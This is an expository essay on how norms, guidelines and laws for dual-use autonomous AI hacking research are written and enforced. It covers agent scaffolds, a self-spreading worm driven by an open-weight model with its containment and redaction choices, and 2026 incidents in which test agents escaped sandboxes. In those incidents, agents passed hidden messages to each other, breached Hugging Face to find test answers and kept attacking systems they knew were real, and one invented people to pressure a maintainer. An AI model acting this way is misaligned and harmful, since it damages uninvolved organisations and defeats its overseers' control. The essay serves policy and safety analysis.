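# Shared norms for dual-use autonomous security research: how they are written, adopted and trusted

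## Autonomous security research and the rules it needs

Autonomous security research is the study of AI agents that find and exploit software flaws with little or no human direction. Researchers build these agents to fix flaws before criminals exploit them and to measure how dangerous new AI models have become. The work is dual-use, meaning that its methods or results can help both defenders and attackers. An agent can get out of its test environment and attack other people's systems, or someone can use the published code in an attack. The field began with a few experiments in 2023. By December 2026, a single review covered 111 studies (Markovic, *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, 2026). Researchers, companies and governments disagree about what rules this work needs and who should write them.

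### Penetration testing, by people and by agents

Autonomous security research grew out of penetration testing. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines penetration testing as security testing in which assessors imitate real attacks to find ways around the defences of an application, system or network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares it to a health check that catches high blood pressure before it does damage. A vulnerability scanner checks only whether a flaw might be present, while a penetration tester also exploits the flaw to prove that it exists and show how far an intruder could get.

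The NIST handbook divides a test into four phases. During planning, the testers and the owner of the systems agree on rules and goals, and no testing takes place. During discovery, the testers gather information about the target and compare it with databases of known flaws. Then they attack, and each success can open further parts of the network and send them back to discovery. Reporting, the fourth phase, runs alongside the other three.

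Because the attacks are real, they can break systems. Scarfone and colleagues warn that experienced testers can reduce this risk but never remove it. Contracts have to deal with the remaining risk. Under the British government's guidance *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, departments must get explicit consent from any supplier whose software they want to test, and outside testers should agree to stop at once if they disrupt the service.

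An autonomous offensive agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out attack steps against computers with little or no human direction. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) describes a deliberately small one, written in 630 lines of code at TU Wien, Vienna's technical university. Its planner keeps a list of tasks and picks the next one. Its executor turns that task into commands, runs them on a machine inside the target network, reads the output, corrects its errors and returns a summary. The planner then revises the list. Happe and Cito tested the agent with two commercial models on a practice network of three domains, which are separately administered groups of Windows computers. Both models took over at least one domain in every run and all three domains in three out of five runs. The cheaper model cost an average of $1.75 an hour.

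Those 630 lines are only the scaffold, the program that connects a language model to its tools and its target. Nearly all the capability comes from the model, which somebody else made.

### Who does the research

Universities publish most openly. Happe and Cito's audit *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) covers 54 papers, up to June 2026, that each present an offensive agent. Nineteen were preprints, which authors post online without waiting for peer review.

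AI companies test their own models before release. OpenAI rates a model's cyber abilities as "Critical" if, without human help, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal. Before releasing its model Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

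Governments run laboratories too. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds mock company networks and has models attack them. In April 2026 a model completed its small, weakly defended network for the first time. By December two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network in every completed run, although its designers had not planted a way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result measures the models' capabilities rather than what a customer could get from them.

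Private security firms do similar work under contract or for their own products. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a test by the security firm Irregular on real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none in the top category. Ordinary testing firms are more cautious. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports research by CREST, a body that certifies such firms. The research found that 81% of providers of threat-led tests, which are modelled on known attackers, use AI beyond experiments but give it little autonomy.

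A university researcher needs approval from an ethics board and a conference, while a company's red team, the staff who attack its own systems, may need neither. No single authority oversees all the groups doing this research, which is one reason common rules are hard to establish.

### How agents differ from older tools

Security testers have always used software that could do harm if misused, and the profession managed without special rules for most of it. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) argues that AI agents differ because they loosen limits on what a tool does, what it can damage and who can use it, all at once.

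Older tools follow fixed rules and give nearly the same result each time, whereas a language model's choices vary from run to run, and its explanation for a step may be made up afterward. This makes it difficult to review safety before use or investigate an accident. The scaffold's maker also gradually loses control, since any user can plug in a newer model. Cochise's results improved by a factor of 16 to 25 with the models that appeared around November 2025.

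The damage an autonomous agent could do is open-ended. A programmer who writes an exploit for one flaw knows to warn the maker of the flawed software, but an agent given a goal and a set of tools has no single company whose software is at risk. Happe and colleagues compare building such an agent to teaching students how to break in. A web page with hidden instructions can also redirect an agent to somebody else's computers, and in 2026 agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out and compromised outside services.

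Offensive security skills used to take years of training, during which people also absorbed the ethics of the trade, but now a beginner can rent an autonomous system that has those skills.

Each of these shifts has a precedent, and Happe and colleagues base their argument on what kept the precedents safe. Fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until something fails, are unpredictable in what they find, but they need serious infrastructure to run and produce only an inert list of faults. Nessus, a network scanner, could cause a catastrophe if someone ran it on the fragile control systems of a power plant, but few people can get into a power plant, and testers with access follow agreed rules. Metasploit gave many more people ready-made exploits, but its modules are curated and a human operator picks the target. In each case one limit was gone and the other two made up for it, which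 is no longer possible once all three are gone.

This argument is conceptual and does not rest on any measurement of harm. Some limit on users also remains, because the strongest models run on their makers' servers, where the makers can screen requests and close accounts. That protection lasts only until open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the maker's control, reach the same abilities. In a 2026 comparison, AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Rules that depend on screening therefore have to assume that its protection lasts only months.

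### One project, from building to release

Rules would have to cover agents that test live networks, such as ARTEMIS, built by Stanford University, Carnegie Mellon University and the firm Gray Swan AI. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested it on a university's live computer-science network alongside ten paid professionals. The better of its two versions, which cost $59 an hour, found nine valid flaws and outperformed nine of the ten professionals. The other version, which cost $18 an hour, outperformed five.

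While building an agent, researchers have to decide how to contain it, that is, which technical and organisational measures will keep it inside its test environment. Cochise keeps the agent's code and logs on a separate computer that the agent can't reach, and the target network can stay offline. Lin and colleagues didn't have that option because their network was in daily use, so they relied mostly on people. A team member watched the agent at all times and could kill the process, shut down its machine or cut its connection, while the university's IT staff watched the network. This arrangement is strong for two 16-hour runs but would be hard to keep up for hundreds of agents, and one version of ARTEMIS already had up to eight sub-agents working in parallel.

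The models' own safeguards provided little protection. Two other agents refused the task outright, but ARTEMIS, which ran on the same underlying models, did not. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the scaffold and its prompts.

Rules for running the agent have to define which targets it may attack. In this test, the team allowed attacks on 12 subnets, or sections of the network, with about 8,000 machines. Everything else was out of bounds, including the rest of the university and any outside supplier or cloud provider. The team also banned certain effects on permitted machines, such as outages, lasting data loss and locked accounts. They saw no breach of either rule. Rules for this stage would also have to cover near misses, which are events that could have caused harm outside the test but did not, and specify who is told about them.

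When researchers publish, they usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the maker of the flawed software privately and publish after a fix or an agreed date. Lin and colleagues worked with the IT staff until every flaw was repaired, and only then described some of them in print. If a fix is impossible or slow, researchers can redact the details that would most help an attacker. Neither practice covers the agent itself very well, because its methods will work on systems whose owners have never heard of the study.

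The last question is who should get the code. The ARTEMIS team released theirs publicly. They argued that the tool serves defenders as well as attackers, that it adds little risk when similar tools are public and easy to build, that regulators need evidence, and that other scientists must be able to repeat the work. They also noted that many organisations cannot afford human testers or closed commercial agents. The claim about added risk is the weakest because it reflects the situation in December 2025. Anyone who downloads the code today can connect it to a much stronger model, and the team cannot take it back.

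Vetted access, the alternative to full release or full secrecy, means giving code, data or models only to people who have passed a check and accepted conditions. AI companies already do this with models through programs such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which serve selected defenders (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). Academics rarely do it with agents. Of the 54 papers in Happe and Cito's audit, 21 came with public code, and researchers stated in four that they were withholding or restricting code for security reasons.

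### From norm to law

An answer to any of these questions can carry very different force, depending on who can enforce it.

A norm is a rule, written or unwritten, that members of a community follow and expect each other to follow. Only peers enforce it, by thinking less of those who break it. Coordinated disclosure worked this way for years, although some practitioners objected that only immediate publication would make defenders act.

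A guideline is a written rule or recommendation that its authors cannot themselves enforce. The NIST handbook is a guideline for everyone outside the US government, who can choose whether to use it.

A technical standard is precise enough for an assessor to check whether someone meets it. Certifiers enforce it by withholding certificates, and customers by hiring someone else. The NCSC's CHECK scheme sets such standards for penetration tests of British public bodies, and government guidance encourages departments to use certified teams.

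Conferences and journals can enforce a condition of publication by rejecting papers that don't meet it. Happe and Cito found that six leading security conferences reserved the right to do this in their ethics requirements for 2026. Rejection matters a great deal to a doctoral student, but it doesn't affect a company that never submits its work or stop anyone from posting a preprint.

Law binds people whether they agree or not, and courts and regulators enforce it. It can also exempt research, as the European Union's AI Act does for systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research. Happe and colleagues think it is unclear whether an agent keeps this exemption once its developers release the code.

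A rule can move from one of these forms to another. Four of the six conferences now ask for coordinated disclosure, at least when a paper reports new flaws.

Much of the current effort to write rules takes place in forums, which are meetings or standing bodies where researchers, companies and sometimes governments work to agree on common practice. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Autonomous AI Agents in Computer Security* (2026) was a week-long workshop in Germany for 25 people, four of them from companies. Its organisers planned a joint manifesto. The Frontier Model Forum, which Meserole directs, is a permanent body with six large AI and technology companies as members. What a forum writes is at first a guideline for those who did not take part, and it gains force when peers, customers, conferences or legislators adopt it.

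### Where the positions part

Some researchers and companies want to write the rules together, arguing that they know the systems and can revise a rule as quickly as the models change. Others want an outside body with the power to inspect laboratories and punish violations, arguing that people who write their own rules have reasons to keep them mild. Opponents of shared restrictions reply that criminals ignore codes of conduct, so redaction and vetted access mostly hold back defenders. The camps disagree about whether a forum can agree on a rule specific enough to be broken, and whether people follow such a rule out of conviction, for fear of losing a publication or a customer, or under threat of law. They also disagree about what the public learns from a company's signature, since the company may or may not have changed how its laboratories work.

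## The case for rules written by researchers and companies together

People who want researchers and companies to write the rules together argue that whoever runs the experiments sees the hazards first. A containment rule has to require the right barrier, and nobody can say which barriers an agent will get around until somebody has watched one try. Companies have much of that experience. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026). A code drafted by universities alone would miss what those companies learned.

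Happe and colleagues also argue that lawmaking is slow and that a country that regulates alone gives people a reason to do the work somewhere else. Regulators also face the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, nobody has the data to judge its effects, and by the time the data exist, its users have settled into habits that are hard to change. Standards that researchers adopt early could fill the gap.

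Their precedent is the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement between states on exports of weapons and dual-use goods. In 2013 its members added intrusion software to the list of controlled items. The wording hindered ordinary security work, such as sharing details of a flaw with a colleague abroad or paying foreign researchers who report one. Researchers, software vendors and the platforms that run such payments protested from 2015 to 2017. The United States declined to apply the text as written, and negotiators narrowed it. Happe and colleagues conclude that the security community should help draft any future controls. The episode is good evidence that governments write poor rules when they leave practitioners out, but weaker evidence that practitioners can write the rules alone, because here they were correcting a text that governments had written and could enforce.

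Supporters also expect people to follow rules they helped to write. This is plausible, since practitioners are unlikely to write rules that no working laboratory can follow. For the same reason, a sceptic will suspect them of making the rules too lenient.

### A worm that adapts to its targets

The fullest example of researchers setting their own safeguards is *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Nicolas Papernot's laboratory at the University of Toronto. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. Older worms such as WannaCry, which disrupted systems in 150 countries in 2017, carried a fixed set of exploits, so patching the targeted flaws could stop them. The Toronto team wanted to know whether a small open-weight model could drive a worm that works out a new attack for each machine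 it reaches.

Earlier evaluations had found such models too weak to be a serious threat. If they were wrong, the screening that AI companies apply to their own models would not help against this kind of worm, because it runs its own model on the machines it captures.

The team built a mock company network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows systems and small connected devices, and planted at least one realistic flaw in each. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor. In each of 15 runs, the researchers started one copy and left it alone for seven days. Because the worm could alter its own code, they used separate programs rather than its logs to check which machines it had taken over.

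On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, gained administrator control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines (70%) and started copies of itself on 20.4 (62%). The paper gives 73.8% for the share of machines taken over because it divides 23.1 by the 31.3 flaws identified instead of the 33 machines. Only 44% of attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but the copies kept retrying difficult machines until one of them got in. The worm needed about five days to reach half the network.

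The worm also exploited flaws that became public after the model's training ended. On three more machines, the team planted flaws made public in April and May 2026. Given published information about them, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

The test conditions favoured the worm. Every machine had a flaw and could reach every other machine, and none ran defensive software. In *A new AI-powered computer worm* (Goldman, 2026), Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security-testing firm Dvuln, says that monitoring and access controls in a real company could change the outcome dramatically. The worm's copies in the main experiments also shared a pool of processors, because the laboratory had only 30. In a separate test, the worm set up its model on a captured processor in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%).

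The experiment shows that a worm of this kind can work, but not how far it would spread if people tried to stop it. That is enough to raise the question of rules, because a university laboratory had built a self-spreading attacker from a model that anyone can download, and had to decide how to contain it and what to disclose publicly.

### Keeping the worm in and the details back

Containment had to be strict because the worm could rewrite its own code, which it did several times after failing to attack a machine or copy itself. The team concluded that they could not rely on safeguards inside any machine the worm might capture, so they put all the barriers in the host systems underneath the virtual machines, where the worm had no access.

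The defences had four layers. A filter blocked all traffic leaving the virtual machines unless the team had allowed it. A proxy server imitated the internet by serving stored files. Further blocks closed the remaining routes out of the laboratory's servers. A cryptographic check prevented anyone from accidentally starting the agent outside the test environment. Monitoring programs watched these defences and repaired them automatically.

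The university's worm stayed contained, unlike the company models that broke into outside systems in the same year. It ran on a far weaker model than those, so its containment doesn't show that the university was more careful. Guan and colleagues describe their precautions as sufficient for this work and expect future experiments to need more layers of protection.

The team also gave the worm no instructions or tools for covering its tracks, and rejected improvements that would have made it harder to detect unless they were needed to show that the threat was credible. This makes the prototype less useful to anyone who steals it, but a worm built by a criminal may lack the signs that defenders could use to spot this one.

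Before releasing the paper, the team asked the university for guidance and disclosed the threat to several Canadian government bodies. They report that these conversations shaped the containment, the review before publication, the plans for access and the choice of what to publish. University officials also helped protect the equipment from outside attackers.

The team then removed parts of the agent's design, its tools and the name of the model from the paper. For each detail, they considered whether other researchers could still understand the threat without it. They kept the code private, and the university was setting up a process to vet researchers who requested it for defensive work. They also promised to release the test network and document their containment practices when the paper was published, so that others could try out defences safely.

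After doing all this, Guan and colleagues concluded that the benefits of the research outweighed its risks. On their laboratory's website, they write that it would have been unethical not to disclose the findings, because criminals and states are probably doing similar work.

### From one laboratory's practice to common criteria

The Toronto team found no existing test network that was secure, realistic and fast enough, so they built one. They also report that this kind of research required new institutional processes. The next laboratory would have to repeat that work or skip it. The team therefore asks for field-wide standards, starting with containment.

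Guan and colleagues want peers to review containment separately from the science, with minimum requirements for network isolation, monitoring and kill switches. Separating the two makes sense because a conference referee judges whether a result is new and sound, may know little about isolating a network, and reads the paper after the agent has run. The recommendation leaves open who would review containment and when, but the review would have to take place before the experiment to prevent an escape.

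A review of the field, *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), suggests what a laboratory could submit. The laboratory would describe its set-up, including the agent's tools and privileges, the possible routes out of the network and the threats it has considered. It would also state a limit on the risk of escape and either measure or justify that limit. The review also found that the field still lacks a tested protocol for experiments that change a powerful model's ordinary safeguards. Reviewers could therefore start with a checklist, but they would not yet know how much protection it provides.

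The Toronto team asks for shared criteria for redaction that balance researchers' need to reproduce results against the risk of misuse. The team suggests borrowing from dual-use review in biosecurity and from coordinated disclosure, but doesn't draft the criteria.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contains a draft procedure for withholding material in a neighbouring field, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. A committee would fill in and sign a five-part form each time researchers wanted to withhold something. The form covers who could misuse the material and at what scale, how likely and how serious the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, how much to disclose, and when to reconsider. In a company, the internal safety team could replace an external expert where the knowledge is proprietary, but more significant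 claims would still need a named external reviewer. If someone contested a decision, a committee with at least half new members would review it.

Much of the Toronto team's ethics statement would fit on this form. The team discusses who might misuse the worm, what harm could follow and why they withheld the code. They don't set a date for reconsidering the redactions, although a detail that would have helped an attacker in June 2026 may be common knowledge a year later. A shared form would have prompted them to choose a date.

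Happe and colleagues offer a longer list of recommendations for researchers:

- A human should oversee any agent that runs outside a contained test environment.
- Researchers should put defence first and keep attack components behind controlled access.
- Conferences and journals should require a structured assessment of who gains more from the work, attackers or defenders, what safeguards exist, whether the authors can undo a release, and how easily others could use it.
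- Toolmakers should build in logging and publish a safety review of which actions the scaffold is meant to refuse and which it cannot prevent.
- They should also name the exact models they used and test at least two, so that readers can tell how much of the result comes from the scaffold.

These rules are specific enough to check a study against, and the Toronto experiment follows some of them and breaks another. No human supervised the worm's decisions, which the list allows because the test environment was contained. But the team ran its agent on one model and didn't name it. Happe and colleagues want models named so that others can interpret the results, while the Toronto team worried that naming the model could help somebody build the worm. Both reasons are good, so a shared guideline would have to specify which takes priority in which circumstances.

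### One team judging its own work

One team's careful conduct does not create a norm. The ARTEMIS team, which also published its reasons, released its agent's code in December 2025. Six months later, the Toronto team kept its code private. The tools were different, and the case for secrecy is stronger for a self-spreading worm, but the teams had no common standard for deciding what to release.

Supporters of joint rules can reply that this is why researchers need a forum. Separate teams have already worked out most of the questions and some of the answers, but they still have to agree on the cases where their answers differ. The Toronto team's ethics statement follows standards in the computer-security community, and the team cites the call for papers of USENIX Security 2026, one of the field's leading conferences, as an example. The laboratory was therefore following a rule that researchers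 had written for one another. It may have done so because the team believed in the rule or because they wanted a conference to accept their work, and the ethics statement doesn't show which.

A harder objection is that the researchers decided for themselves whether the benefits of their work outweighed its risks. Papernot started and supervised the project, handled the discussions with the university and government about its risks, and wrote the ethics statement. David Lie, who reviewed the paper and spoke about it in The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer 'worms' with AI* (2026), is a professor at the same university. A grant in partnership with Canada's defence research agency helped pay for the work. None of this suggests bad faith, and the team consulted more people than the law may have required. Those people gave advice, but it is unclear from the published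 account whether any of them could have stopped the experiment or the paper.

The academic community also had no chance to stop publication, because the preprint came out while peer review was still under way. The researchers defend this on grounds of urgency. Happe and colleagues offer some support, reporting that by July 2026 investigators had documented the first ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely by itself. That shows attackers were automating their work, but not that they were close to an adaptive worm. Any researcher can also suppose that criminals are working on the same idea, and nobody outside can check. If that were enough to justify publication, redaction criteria would rarely keep anything from being published.

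The best reply is that these rules don't require anyone to trust a team's judgement of itself. Guan and colleagues ask for other experts to review containment, and requiring a signed decision and an outside reviewer for redaction would provide a similar check. A government inspector would need many of the same experts to understand what the laboratory had built. But peer review has no way to deal with a team that ignores the reviewers, unless a university, funder or conference agrees to act on their findings.

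In a September interview with Adina Bresge, *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models* (2026), Papernot said that the public was relying on "trust instead of proof" about the safety of companies' AI models. He proposed that universities test powerful models in contained environments and report what they find. He argued that they can do this because they work under strict ethical and security guidelines and open their results to scrutiny. The university made the same argument about the worm in its announcement, *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*.

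The worm is an awkward example, though, because its most dangerous parts are withheld, and for now outsiders have to take them on trust. Vetted access is supposed to let qualified outsiders examine those parts, but Guan and colleagues say on the laboratory's website that they are still working with the university to establish the vetting process. They give no criteria for who would qualify.

This case also only partly supports the claim that researchers work easily across borders. The team's members came from Canada and Britain, and one worked at the software company ServiceNow. But a worm could spread anywhere, and the team reports briefing only Canadian authorities. It invited other governments to get in touch. A common norm could specify which countries to warn and when, so that warnings would not depend on which officials happened to read the paper.

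The request for containment standards gained wider support in October 2026, when 420 scientists urged organisations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable models to disconnect them from the internet by default. Their letter, *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), also called for an international body to standardise containment methods that allow more access, and to record failures. Governments and a wide range of AI and security experts would be consulted in setting up the body, so practitioners would still take part in the drafting.

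Papernot and Jürgen Cito, one of Happe's co-authors, both signed the letter. They had called for standards from within the research community, and now wanted an international institution as well. The signatories argued that voluntary commitments by industry were not enough, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Their recommendations cover containment and incident reporting, but not the common criteria on redaction and access that the Toronto team also requested.

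## The case for an outside body with power to enforce

People who want an outside enforcer argue first that a company testing an offensive agent gets the results, while much of the damage if the agent escapes falls on people who never agreed to take part. Economists call such harm an externality, and they expect people to take too little care when somebody else bears it. Competition adds to the problem, because a company that stops work to rebuild its test networks may fall behind one that doesn't. Companies that write rules together are under the same pressure, so each has a reason to ask for a mild rule and to bend it when a release is due.

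*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, describes how an outside enforcer could work. Federal agencies would sort AI models into hazard levels and set the safeguards for each level, as they already do for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, an arrangement modelled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants. Companies that hid known risks would face penalties. The proposal notes that the Pentagon posts staff in its contractors' factories rather than waiting for a weapon to misfire, whereas outside researchers usually see an AI company's work only after something has gone wrong.

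The argument depends on the claim that laboratories neglect precautions they already know how to take. The best evidence comes from the summer of 2026, when several organisations reported that agents under test had attacked outsiders.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym at the time, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws on its own. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. To measure everything the models could do, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it applies to its customers' models. Most of the damage came from agents running on a research model that the company never meant to release.

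The test machines had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software from an internal server that was online. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training runs had left each other messages on this server since 12 May and had used it to reach the internet since 26 May. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents overloaded the server and it went down. The security team rebuilt it and the evaluations resumed, but the leaders of the response didn't know the agents had been leaving messages on it. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages and getting online again.

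From 10 July they attacked Hugging Face, looking for the answers to the test. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on other services and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. OpenAI's customer data and products were unharmed.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and made it public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July and published a full technical report on 26 August.

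Some of this would have been difficult to prevent. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, the isolated computer in which an agent works, and the agents got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about. The missed warnings are harder to excuse, and OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of them. It had also built monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and used them on many of its training runs but not on this evaluation. The company estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

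### Anthropic, Meta, Google and a shared tester

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and by the next day had identified three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three involved test environments from the security firm Irregular, in which a model had to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left access open without either of them knowing.

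The most serious incident involved a real company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company, extracted credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Each time, it recognised that the system was real and carried on. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company whose credentials the model then stole and used. A research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

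The earliest of these attacks took place in April. Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two it managed to reach had noticed nothing. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. It judged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

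According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the firm normally checks that an invented company doesn't share its name with a real one, but it missed this little-known web address. Models from several of its customers then attacked the same site. The attacks were hard to spot because they happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

Axios reports that by late August Meta had also acknowledged that its models had hacked real systems during tests before release. Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems on separate occasions earlier in the year. The Wall Street Journal first reported this on 18 September, two months after OpenAI's disclosure. Geller (2026), in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, attributes Google's incidents to the same defects in test environments that had caused the other companies'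 incidents.

Several of the disclosures came from one faulty scenario at Irregular, so there were fewer separate mistakes than companies involved. This suggests that an inspector could do the most good by checking shared suppliers, since a single check at Irregular would have protected several companies' tests.

### The British institute's own incident

In the same weeks, agents being tested by AISI, the British government's laboratory, took actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers the exercise, in which seven models attempted a cyber challenge on two simulated networks, 122 times in all. The institute had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools and work as a human attacker would, and it had switched off the companies' filters against misuse. Agents took 19 such actions across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and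 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

The failure was AISI's decision to allow the agents internet access, not an escape from a sandbox. AISI had judged that access acceptable for weaker models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had some reason to reconsider, since on 21 July it had published its finding that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Nobody had told the agents not to target real people, and the evaluation had no live monitoring. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour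 began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI published its account on 4 August.

### What an outside rule could have changed

The claim about ordinary precautions holds up well. Checking that a network was sealed and watching a dangerous test while it ran required no new science. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, where it needed several. An inspector with a short checklist could have prevented the incidents at Irregular. The OpenAI case is less clear, because a sandbox that had passed the company's own tests might well have passed an inspector's too. A rule for that case would have had to require live monitoring and specify who must stop a test after an alert. OpenAI has since written such a rule for itself. After the most severe alerts,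 staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

The companies' accounts of their own failures also became less flattering with time. On 30 July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its makers intend). A month later it also named two alignment failures. The models had explained away signs that their targets were real and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. OpenAI did not mention the May and June warnings in its first disclosure. Both companies were still investigating when they first published, and both corrected the record themselves. But for several weeks the public had only the milder version, and the outside researchers who later examined the OpenAI case did so by agreement with the company.

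Evidence that competition caused the failures is weaker. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. Anthropic reports that by the spring of 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and it suspects that flawed environments contributed to the incidents. This connects haste with harm, but a company can hurry for reasons other than competition. Companies also slowed down without being ordered to. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April, before it knew of any break-in, and in late August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run.

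Anthropic argues that preventing a race to the bottom across the field requires government and industry to coordinate in a way that others can verify. Some of its leaders also signed an industry letter calling for more coordination. Anthropic competes in this market and accepts much of the supporters' reasoning about competition, though it asks for coordination rather than an inspector.

### The scientists' letter and the duty to report

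*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* treats the summer's incidents as evidence that developers need better ways to make models behave predictably. It also calls them an irresponsible lapse in standard security practice, which stronger sandboxes and procedures would have prevented, and asks for work on both problems.

Besides disconnection by default and an international standards body, the signatories call for mandatory reporting. Laboratories would have to report every security incident involving a containment failure to that body, and the reports would eventually become public. The signatories argue that this would let other researchers learn from mistakes and let the public hold laboratories to account.

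The summer's dates suggest that a duty to report would have done little to speed up disclosure. The organisations that reported on themselves did so fairly quickly once they knew what had happened. OpenAI went public one day after it connected its agents to the intrusion, Anthropic six days after it identified its cases and AISI a week after its alert. The long delays came before discovery. Anthropic's first break-in went unnoticed from April to July, and only a duty to monitor would have shortened that delay, because an organisation can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed.

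A reporting duty could have made a large difference in OpenAI's case. OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet without permission on 26 May, and staff noticed such access within days. This was already a containment failure, although no outsider had been harmed. A reporting duty would have required OpenAI to investigate it in writing about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and other laboratories might have checked their own networks in June. Anthropic began its review within two days of OpenAI's announcement, so an earlier warning would plausibly have led to an earlier search. The duty would have had this benefit only if it covered near misses as well as break-ins.

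The signatories don't specify who would give the new body its mandate, how it would compel a company to report, or what penalty a company would face for refusing. Their proposal would have outsiders write the norms and keep the records, but it would still need a government to enforce the norms.

### What governments have done so far

No government appears to have answered the letter directly. Britain set out plans the same month in AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The prime minister had committed the country on 22 September to work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable systems. AISI intends to help establish best practice with industry, which could later inform formal technical standards. It is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for the companies, so Britain is writing a guideline in the terms of the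 first section. Australia's government has also published guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident, and on 1 October it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most evaluation work was resuming. In the meantime it had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring evaluations while they run, and revised the evaluations and their environments. Staff now have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, and they check that an agent can solve the task by the intended route. Britain's NCSC helped with the work. The reforms are sensible, and they match what Anthropic now asks of outside testers. But AISI describes the pause as its own response and set its own conditions for ending it, much as the companies did. The episode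 is therefore good evidence that a careful laboratory can reform itself, but it is little evidence about outside enforcement.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House had finished a framework for testing advanced AI models by early August, under a deadline set by an executive order of 2 June. Before a model is released to the public, the tests measure how well it can carry out cyberattacks. Companies can choose whether to take part. The framework also doesn't measure how well a laboratory contains its models, which was the problem that appeared in the summer. A company could cooperate fully and still leave internet access open during its own experiments.

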